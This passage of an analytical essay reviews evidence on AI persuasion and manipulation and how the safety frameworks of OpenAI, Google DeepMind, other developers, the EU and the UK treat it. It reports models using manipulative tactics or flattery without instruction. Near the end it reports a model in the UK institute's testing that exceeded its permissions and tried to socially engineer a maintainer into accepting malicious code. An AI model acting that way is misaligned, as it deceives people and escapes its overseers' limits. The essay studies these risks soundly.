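Chatbots might also persuade people without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for this in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations used 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. One language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and another searched the chatbot's replies for 40 persuasive techniques. The chatbot had instructions to persuade in only some of the conversations.

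Without such instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique in the AI replies was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of them and 22.6% of the human comments. Humans used negative emotions and personal testimony more often than the AI did.

The near-100% figure sounds alarming mainly because the definition is so broad. An answer to why bread rises counts as a logical appeal if it gives a reason. Long replies also have more room for a technique than quick comments do. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive, and because their users were simulated, the audit could not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. It does show that ordinary answers already contain the reasons and evidence that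 work well in persuasion experiments. Whether these influence people depends on whether they consistently favor one side, which the audit did not measure.

The models used selective framing much more when they were instructed to persuade than in ordinary use. The share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect was also 17.6 percentage points lower, at 3.7%.

The models also encouraged users in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall, and complimented users more often when they shared personal stories. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that this could validate harmful beliefs or lead people to rely on the AI instead of seeking professional help. However, the models did not compliment people more often than humans did, so the audit gives little support to the idea that AI is unusually flattering.

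Flattery would be difficult to detect with the usual measure of persuasion, the average change in opinion. Suppose a chatbot agrees with everyone, so support for a policy rises by five points among its supporters and falls by five among its opponents. If the two groups are the same size, the average change is zero, even though every person has become more extreme. To detect the effect, researchers would have to check whether opinions had spread further apart.

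Using a chatbot for a long time may change things other than people's opinions on issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports that AI support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Before the trial, participants said whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, a human, or both. They were randomly assigned to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects, or anything they liked, and to either type or speak.

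This change in whom people turn to could matter more than a small shift in opinion on a policy. Both of Barnes' milder definitions of powerful persuasion depend on a lasting relationship with an AI. Someone who brings more of their problems to a chatbot gives it more chances to influence them, deliberately or not. But four weeks of assigned daily conversations is much less than a lasting relationship, and nobody has yet linked a preference for AI support to later changes in political or moral opinions.

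### Is the lack of visible influence good evidence?

In the autumn of 2026, three commentators tried to explain why AI persuades so well in experiments but seems to have so little effect elsewhere. Simon argues that persuasion has several bottlenecks, since it is difficult to get someone's attention and even harder to shift a view they already hold. The same obstacles would limit good uses, such as helping people give up smoking. The reply rates support the point about attention. The point about existing views has less support, because experiments have repeatedly shifted such views, including belief in conspiracy theories.

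Tadepalli makes a related argument, calling the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default, and because their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. Kalla's experiment, which came out nine days after Tadepalli's post, partly tests this. The covert and open groups came from the same pool of volunteers, so weak beliefs among volunteers can't explain why one open conversation had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Weak beliefs could still have made both effects larger than they would be among the general public.

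Tadepalli cites the midterms as evidence that AI persuasion is absent from the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending, lost heavily, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that if AI messages changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

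This doesn't follow. An AI-generated advertisement is a static message, and no experiment has clearly shown that AI makes better static messages than people do, so a failed advertisement would reveal little about chatbots. The result also doesn't show that the advertisements failed, because Republicans might have done even worse without them. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, including who answers them and who turns out to vote.

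Even a superb chatbot would have no visible effect on these results, so they can't show how well a chatbot argues. With the figures used earlier, a campaign that texted every voter in a district would change the intentions of 0.07% of them. If each of those people switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would move by 0.14 points, which is too small to detect given a four-point polling error.

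Tadepalli's other main evidence is the record of covert foreign campaigns. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many of them faked engagement by having ChatGPT reply to their own posts. This is decent evidence that producing text easily does not create an audience, but it is poor evidence about persuasion, because a message that nobody reads can't persuade anyone. The report also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and OpenAI would be less likely to catch one that blended in well. Tadepalli adds that hundreds of fake accounts argued for allowing Nvidia to sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but people mostly notice the clumsy accounts and may miss more convincing ones.

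Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, also gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to the experiments, and so rates current AI as no more persuasive than a typical professional. Linch acknowledges that this lack of influence has some exceptions, and that the experiments may understate what the models could do if someone drew out their full abilities.

But influence in the world depends on opportunity and whether anyone tries, as well as on ability. Human professionals also leave few visible traces. The average political advertisement moves people by about a point, yet no one concludes that advertisers are worse at persuasion than ordinary people. Under Linch's broad definition of persuasion, however, a system that can't get people to listen is a weaker persuader, so the low reply rates count against AI. The comparison would favour humans only if campaigners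 who text strangers did better.

Kalla's experiment is therefore more useful evidence for all three commentators than the elections or the failed propaganda. It randomly assigned people to a conversational AI that had access to them for eight weeks, and found little effect. AI companies have that kind of access, which campaigns lack. No published experiment has given a chatbot the same access and let it raise the subject itself, or follow an issue that its users ask about every day.

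## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk?

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI had a rule against releasing a model that was too persuasive. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the rule eight weeks after Altman's post about superhuman persuasion. The framework was meant to prevent catastrophes, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or death or severe harm to many people. It had four tracked categories, the types of dangerous capability that OpenAI committed to measure and guard against: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy or improve itself. Persuasion included deception and social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password.

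OpenAI rated a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could match. Polished podcasts and one-on-one conversations with campaigners take people a lot of work, but a model that persuasive could produce the equivalent at almost no cost.

| Level | Persuasive effectiveness, in OpenAI's words | What OpenAI feared | What the score meant for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to "reading a low-quality article" | Almost nothing, as such articles are already common | Free to release |
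| Medium | Comparable to "typical human-written content", or to talking with a randomly chosen person | Help for biased journalism, campaigns and ordinary scams | Free to release |
| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | No release until safeguards bring the score down to Medium |
| Critical | Enough to make almost anyone act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets | No further development until safeguards bring the score down to High |

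OpenAI planned to score each model with and without its safeguards. To estimate the worst case without safeguards, testers would use their best instructions and versions of the model trained for misuse. If that score reached High, OpenAI also had to protect the model from theft. If it reached Critical, OpenAI needed dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks of that severity unless someone explicitly told it to.

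One of the framework's two worked examples described a new model scoring High on persuasion. In it, an internal safety group accepts the score and OpenAI's leadership agrees on safeguards, a decision the board could overrule. The company then strengthens its security against thieves such as foreign disinformation groups, and an outside auditor confirms that the safeguards work before the model goes on sale.

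On OpenAI's scale, Medium meant persuading as well as a typical person, and High meant persuading as well as someone who could change a whole country, a role OpenAI did not define. Champion debaters and professional canvassers fall somewhere in the large gap between the two. OpenAI used the word "superhuman" only for Critical, in a sense close to the most demanding one, which is persuading people whom no human could have persuaded. It admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

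### The scores from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

OpenAI published its scores in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

| Model | Date of card | Persuasion score | Tests with human judges or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Borderline Medium | AI articles and chatbots against professionals' articles |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium (overall rating) | Replies to r/changemyview posts |
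| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Replies to r/changemyview posts; political social media posts |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Replies to r/changemyview posts |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | None |

Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o scored above Low, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI measured how articles and chatbots changed participants' opinions on political topics. The AI was more persuasive than articles by professional writers in three of twelve comparisons but not overall, The Siasat Daily's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text* reported. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, the model's text narrowly reached Medium and its voice was rated Low. This evaluation was the closest OpenAI came to the academic experiments, because it measured what people believed.

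For later models, OpenAI relied mainly on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum used in the covert Zurich test. The *o3-mini system card* describes the method. OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive replies written by people, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human judges read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. After 3,000 ratings, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human replies. (Linch's figure of about 78 for GPT-4o is just below this range and may come from a different run.) OpenAI concluded that o3-mini was about as persuasive as people but did not outperform top human writers, and so did not reach the High risk level.

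In a second test, human judges saw two political social media posts by different models and picked the more persuasive one. They chose o1's post over GPT-4o's 53.3% of the time. This test can rank the models, but it can't show how any of them compares with a person.

The remaining tests had no human participants. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which plays someone who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword before GPT-4o guesses what the word is. GPT-4.5 got paid in 57% of MakeMePay games, the highest rate, and won 72% of MakeMeSay games. Deep research, a model that writes long reports from web searches, got paid less often but took more money overall, because GPT-4.5 often asked for only two or three dollars. These games test skills that a scammer would need, but GPT-4o may fall for tricks that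 a person would see through, or resist tricks that would fool a person.

They were also the only persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 card, in which OpenAI (2025) rated the model Medium. A test on people was possible, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues were running one with GPT-4.5 around the same time. The 2023 framework had also suggested more ambitious tests, such as whether a long-term "digital friend" would influence people's politics more if it was an AI, or whether employees would fall for a model's phishing email. None of these tests appears in OpenAI's three cards from early 2025.

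OpenAI was losing confidence in its tests by then. In its *deep research system card*, OpenAI justified the Medium rating mainly by saying that the model was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign, which concerns how people might use the model more than how persuasive it is. In both February cards, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because the real danger also depends on how people personalise, distribute and repeat content. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which can't be measured by rating a single reply.

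### What does a percentile against Reddit users measure?

OpenAI defined the percentile as the chance that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. At the 85th percentile, the model's reply gets the higher rating 85 times in 100.

An AI can reach a high percentile even if its replies are only slightly better than people's. If every human reply scored 3.0 and every AI reply scored 3.1, the AI would be at the 100th percentile, though no reader would care about the difference. The percentile also can't go above 100, so a very good writer and someone capable of changing a country could both have scored 100.

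Beating a typical reply is also much easier than beating the best one. If a model's replies are always at the 85th percentile of human replies, its chance of beating all ten replies in a random sample is 0.85^10, or about 20%. OpenAI was therefore right that this result did not put its models above top human writers. But OpenAI had picked the human replies for being persuasive, so they were probably better than the forum's average.

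The test has other problems as a measure of persuasion. The judges had not written the posts and were not defending opinions of their own, and nobody could argue back. They rated how persuasive a reply seemed, which can differ from how much it changes anyone's mind, as the studies of personalised advertisements suggest. The models may also have seen some of these Reddit discussions during training.

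All this makes the percentile hard to convert into OpenAI's levels. A typical human reply is at the 50th percentile, so a score of 80 to 90 is well above the bottom of Medium. But no percentile corresponds to a country-wide change agent, whose influence comes from an audience, a reputation and years of repetition. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI described results far above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance", but in its framework it had used "superhuman" for an AI that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. A model could easily score that high on the Reddit test without being nearly that persuasive.

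### The April 2025 revision

On 15 April 2025, seven weeks after the deep research card, OpenAI replaced the framework and dropped persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also created a second list, called research categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't qualify for tracking. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons and several kinds of autonomous or deceptive behaviour by models. Persuasion is on neither list, although social engineering is still part of "long-range autonomy", one of the research categories.

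OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with the tools available around 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A foreign government could plausibly use chatbots to swing a close national election. This risk is partly measurable, since experiments can show how much a conversation changes people's views but not how many voters would have one. Whether it is net new is debatable, because governments already pay people to sway elections, though they have never had a skilled persuader for every voter. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet. The wrong winner could start a war or wreck an economy, but only through many later decisions by other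 people. Voters can also remove a bad government at the next election, if a fair one is held.

OpenAI also pointed to severity, writing that the framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It did not discuss the five criteria individually. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

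In January, OpenAI wrote that o3-mini did not reach High, which was a claim about capability. In April, it argued instead that persuasion was not the kind of severe harm its framework covers. That argument would apply even to a much more persuasive model, so the experiments in which AI beat expert humans don't refute it, and OpenAI's decision is not evidence that AI persuasion is weak.

However, OpenAI does not apply the severity argument consistently. AI self-improvement doesn't kill anyone directly either. OpenAI tracks it because faster research could create new dangers more quickly than people can control them, but that harm also depends on a chain of later events. One can argue that this chain is shorter or leads to a much worse outcome, but OpenAI did not make that comparison.

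### What replaced the score?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed three replacements for tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, would cover persuasion. The company would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it would keep investigating misuse, including covert influence operations. It also pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. Such labels might help with fake videos, but they seem to do little against persuasive arguments, since labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

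Under the old framework, OpenAI had to test a model before release, publish a score and hold the model back if the score was too high. The new measures mostly apply after release and target people who break the rules. They are poorly suited to the accidental persuasion that Altman described to Cowen six months later, because there would be no campaign to detect or account to ban.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union and had published by May 2026. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines three tiers of risk, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring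 after release may work better than testing before it. The Preparedness Framework remains in effect alongside this document.

No later system card appears to have restored the persuasion score. The capabilities section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* (2026) has three parts and ends with AI self-improvement, which matches the three tracked categories.

OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything the model did. No finding about persuasion would trigger a similar response under the framework today.

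### Was it a mistake?

There is a good case for the change. Part of it came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who told Fortune anonymously that terms of service seemed a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The risk of such persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and it is vaguer and more ambivalent than the risk that AI helps someone make a chemical weapon.

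A company can train a model to refuse instructions for making nerve gas without making it much less useful, but the ability to explain evidence clearly helps with nearly everything people want from a chatbot, including talking someone out of a conspiracy theory. In its sample scorecard from 2023, OpenAI imagined safeguards that would make a model no more persuasive than a low-quality article, which would also make it a poor tutor or doctor's assistant. Later evidence also supports OpenAI's view that content is only part of the risk. A test of how well a model argues would not have shown that Kalla's covert chatbot would hardly persuade its users over eight weeks, or that most voters ignore campaign texts.

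In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed case against dropping persuasion. He had considered it one of the best parts of the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. (Google later added manipulation to its own.) He accepted that society should deal with ordinary persuasion risks, but he thought no social response could cope with an AI that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He also thought a company has to start measuring persuasion long before AI reaches that point.

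Mowshowitz found only one criterion that might technically exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He argued that persuasion can be irremediable, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo it. An AI at the Critical level could even convince people that it wasn't. He thought OpenAI was treating the danger as "mundane and reversible" and assuming it would stay that way.

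Current evidence supports OpenAI's position on reversibility. Most political effects fade within months, and a second conversation can undo the effect of the first within minutes. But these results are weak evidence about the much stronger persuaders Mowshowitz was writing about. A second chatbot can correct the first only if the person is willing to talk to it.

His complaint that persuasion is not even a research category is harder to answer. OpenAI created the research categories for risks that are immature or difficult to measure, and it had described persuasion that way in February. As a research category, persuasion could not have blocked a release, but OpenAI would have been committed to developing better tests and sharing summaries of the results where feasible. The problems with the Reddit test are good reasons to stop basing release decisions on it, but also to build a better test,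 which university researchers have since shown how to do.

The other reactions that Goldman and Kahn collected were mixed. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, described the change more than he criticised it. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its rules for models and users. He called AI's persuasive power in politics "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, objected that OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous for children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, suspected that OpenAI was putting revenue first.

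Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were getting close to posing them. OpenAI's published scores don't show that this happened, since every model after GPT-4o stayed at Medium and the Reddit percentiles hardly moved. But the scores can't rule it out, because OpenAI never ran the Reddit test on GPT-4.5.

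### The forecast of a "High" score

Some forecasters did expect a High score soon. Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Its question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024 and asked whether OpenAI would report a persuasion score of High or above, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. By late February 2025, the combined estimate of 11 forecasters was 52%.

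Eleven people are too few to represent expert opinion, and one or two more could have shifted the estimate noticeably. Still, it is striking that this group saw about an even chance that OpenAI would announce an AI as persuasive as a country-wide change agent within a year. They may have expected AI to improve quickly, or expected OpenAI to set the bar for High much lower than its wording implied.

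In July 2026, six months after the question was due to be settled, Metaculus showed a 15% chance and no result. The answer should be no under the question's wording, because OpenAI's last published persuasion scores were all Medium.

That answer is useless as a test of AI's persuasive ability. Once OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, it was very unlikely to report a High score however persuasive its models became. We would expect a "no" whether progress had stalled or a model had passed the threshold in June. The fall from 52% to 15% is equally hard to interpret, because forecasters may have noticed that OpenAI had stopped scoring persuasion. Even without the revision, the question depended on OpenAI grading its own product, when a High grade would have delayed a release. A question about whether AI would beat champion debaters in a published experiment would have avoided both problems,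 and the answer by mid-2026 would have been yes.

### Which 2023 level fits the evidence from 2026?

A Medium rating is now too low for what AI can do in conversation. OpenAI's benchmark for Medium was a randomly chosen person, but AI has beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. In 2023, OpenAI considered one-on-one conversations rare and laborious, but AI can now hold them cheaply, at least in writing.

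These results fall far short of the Critical level. That level requires persuading "almost anyone", but even in the expert contests, AI won over fewer than half of a policy's opponents. Changing one's answer about the pension age also requires no sacrifice. The closest thing to a sacrifice in these contests was a tiny donation to charity, which hardly goes against anyone's natural interest.

Whether AI has reached High depends on what OpenAI meant by a country-wide change agent. Its definition compares the persuasiveness of content, and by that measure AI may already qualify, because a famous politician typing anonymously to a stranger for 14 minutes probably would not do much better than a champion debater. But OpenAI worried about High because of the effect on elections, and nothing measured so far comes close to that, partly because so few voters reply to campaign chatbots.

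A High rating also required the comparison to be empirical, and nobody has measured a country-wide change agent in the same way as a chatbot. The evidence therefore supports a score well above the middle of Medium but does not prove that the models reached High. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have left the rating unresolved, because the restrictions applied as soon as it forecast that a model would reach High. Its safety advisers would have had to decide what "country-wide change agent" meant before OpenAI released the models that beat the debaters.

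## How do other developers and regulators treat persuasion?

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for a form of persuasion, "harmful manipulation", to its own. The threshold first appeared in the third version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025. It is one of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if one could reasonably expect this to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

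This standard is demanding because the model has to change what people do as well as what they think, and the harm has to exceed what would happen without generative AI. An AI that beats champion debaters in a debate about the pension age could still be far below the threshold, because winning that debate would not cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, kept the same wording. Google still labels the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. The new version added a lower tier for harms that are significant but not severe. That tier applies to weapons and to models that might escape human control, but not to manipulation.

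Google also sets alert thresholds, which a model should cross before it reaches the critical level. When a model crosses one, Google assesses it more closely and draws up a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, Google has to build safeguards against misuse and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept that argument before Google releases the model to the public.

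Google recommends protecting such a model from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It decided against more expensive security partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI had dropped the category altogether on the similar grounds that persuasion needs society-wide solutions, but Google kept testing for it.

However, Google can take into account whether other companies' models are equally capable and less protected, since releasing its own would then add little risk. This loophole could matter a lot for persuasion, because several companies' models have become good at it at about the same time.

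### How Google tests its models

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google had developed new evaluations for manipulation, some with human participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the first results that November. In Britain, 610 people either talked to an AI or read cards with common arguments for or against a position. The AI had instructions to persuade the person and a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Afterwards, participants rated their opinion again and could sign a petition or donate.

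Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even without instructions to persuade. Google concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold, but did not give that threshold as a number alongside the results, so outsiders can't judge how close it was. Only a few hundred people talked to the models, so the test could also have missed an improvement of several percentage points.

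Google has kept testing for manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, includes an assessment of the model against the manipulation threshold that runs about eleven pages, longer than its assessment for either weapons or cyberattacks.

Google published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two fictional investment funds, one safe and one risky, or chose between two fictional food supplements.

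About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive them. The rest talked to an AI that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The conversations lasted at least five turns. The percentages below come from the study's counts, and those for switching sides cover only people who started on the other side.

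| Task and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave money to a matching cause | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investing: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investing: staked a real bonus on the choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

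The AI was clearly more persuasive than the cards on investing, including when people had to stake a bonus. On policy, it changed more people's minds, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. On health, only the AI instructed to manipulate persuaded significantly more people to switch.

In the policy conversations, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but was about equally persuasive either way. People were less likely to be persuaded when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear or guilt when people were already resisting.

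The counts of tactics are also rough. Another language model did the counting, and it was right on 95% of the clear examples but only 57% of a set chosen for its difficult cases.

The study also can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. It compares a conversation with a set of cards, and an honest chatbot might have beaten the cards by just as much. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling what they measured "persuasive efficacy". The cards differed between tasks. Those on health were made to look like reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective, which may partly explain why the AI looked weakest there.

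Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money when the topic was policy or health, even though the persuasion strengthened their existing views less often. Results from a few hundred British people, like those Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, may therefore not generalize well to users elsewhere.

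The experiments also involved a bonus of only about a pound, which is far from severe harm. Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI could ruin someone's finances, so Google has to judge how small effects would translate into large ones. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the results don't necessarily predict what people would do outside the laboratory. King writes that Google is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs, and that it will extend the research to audio, video and AI agents.

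A threshold for ability doesn't control how willing a model is to persuade. In August 2025, outside testers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus nearly always tried to persuade people of controversial or conspiratorial claims when asked, but tried less often on plainly harmful topics. The same testers reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse even though Google was the company with a formal manipulation threshold.

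### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including these three.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about persuasion because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. It had already measured how persuasive its Claude models were, but still didn't know what score should be a cause for concern.

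Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use, mainly weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI. Neither set a persuasion threshold like Google's. xAI committed to measuring how often its models lie under pressure. Lying is one form of manipulation, but this test can't measure whether anyone believes the lies.

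Leaving persuasion out doesn't mean that Meta or xAI considers it a low risk. A company may leave it out because nobody knows how to measure the harm, or because it relies on rules for users instead. Anthropic's explanation shows that a company can take the risk seriously without making commitments about it.

### The EU's code of practice

European rules fill some of these gaps. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that helps the makers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. (Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.)

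The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

This definition is broader than Google's threshold in one respect. An AI that talked a single finance minister into a disastrous decision would be relevant even if it didn't influence the public. The published experiments don't cover this case, since their participants are mostly members of the public recruited online.

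The AI Act also bans some manipulation, whichever model is involved. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the ban covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The researchers think both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by its effects, and argue that developers should also count attempts, because the model's behaviour is the main thing anyone can reliably observe before release. Their own results weaken this argument, since the number of attempts was a poor guide to how many people changed their minds.

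A sample framework by METR (2025) shows how a company could follow the code. For each of the four risks, the company decides what level would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. It then tests its models, applies safeguards, monitors the models after release, brings in independent assessors and reports its findings.

OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation in Europe even though it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The removal doesn't formally conflict with the code, which doesn't specify which company document must cover the risk, and OpenAI now covers it in its Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI's main argument for the removal was that persuasion didn't meet its own definition of severe harm, and the code doesn't allow signatories to skip manipulation for that reason.

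OpenAI can still comply with only a light assessment of manipulation. Its framework sets no risk tiers for manipulation, so it is unclear what result would count as unacceptable. The code has put manipulation back on the list of risks OpenAI assesses, but it has not restored anything like the old rule that a High score blocks a release.

### The UK's measurements

Much of the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, conducts its own research and funds outside researchers. Its staff helped lead the 2025 experiments with nearly 77,000 people and the contests against expert persuaders. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review from December, counts dozens of studies over two years with more than 80,000 participants.

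The institute's clearest evidence of a trend comes from the 2025 experiments, in which models became more persuasive with more computing power and after further training by their developers. The later contests can't show whether that trend continued, because they covered different political issues and their main results average several models. Google's comparison of two Gemini generations found no significant gain. Tracking progress properly would require testing each major new model on the same questions with similar people.

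The institute's review also lists signs of AI influence outside experiments. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and extremists have used it to expand their recruitment. The institute notes that these cases don't show how effective the AI was.

During the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do. Among other things, it used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Google's manipulation threshold deals with people who misuse a model, so it isn't designed for a model that starts manipulating someone to finish its own task. Google would have to catch that through its separate rules on models that undermine human control.

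### What would a high score lead to?

| Body | What it measures | Which outcome is severe | What a high result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Effect of a model told to manipulate; how often it uses manipulative tactics | Large-scale harm from changed beliefs and behaviour | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before release |
| OpenAI | No persuasion score since early 2025; looks for misuse after release | Influence operations and election interference, with no tiers | Nothing specified in advance |
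| Anthropic (2024 policy) | Persuasion, in a separate study | Not defined for persuasion | No commitment |
| Meta and xAI (2025 frameworks) | Lying, at xAI | Not defined for persuasion | No commitment specific to persuasion |
| EU code | Manipulation, with tests that companies choose | Distorted beliefs or behaviour among large populations or key decision-makers | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable |
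| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly persuasion | Sets no threshold | Publication; it can't block a release |

The institute has the strongest measurements of persuasion but no power over releases. The companies that make those decisions have weaker tests or none. A company could fix this with fairly little effort by adopting the institute's methods and announcing in advance what result would make it hold back a model.

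Beating champion debaters would probably not have delayed a model under any of the current rules. Google would first have to conclude that severe harm was likely to follow, and a signatory of the EU code would have to find that the result crossed a threshold the signatory had set for itself.

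## Did AI surpass people at persuasion before it surpassed them at other work?

Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. Researchers can put a rough date on superhuman persuasion, but the date for superhuman general intelligence depends on what "general intelligence" means. Forecasts based on different definitions are more than twenty years apart.

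### What would count as superhuman general intelligence?

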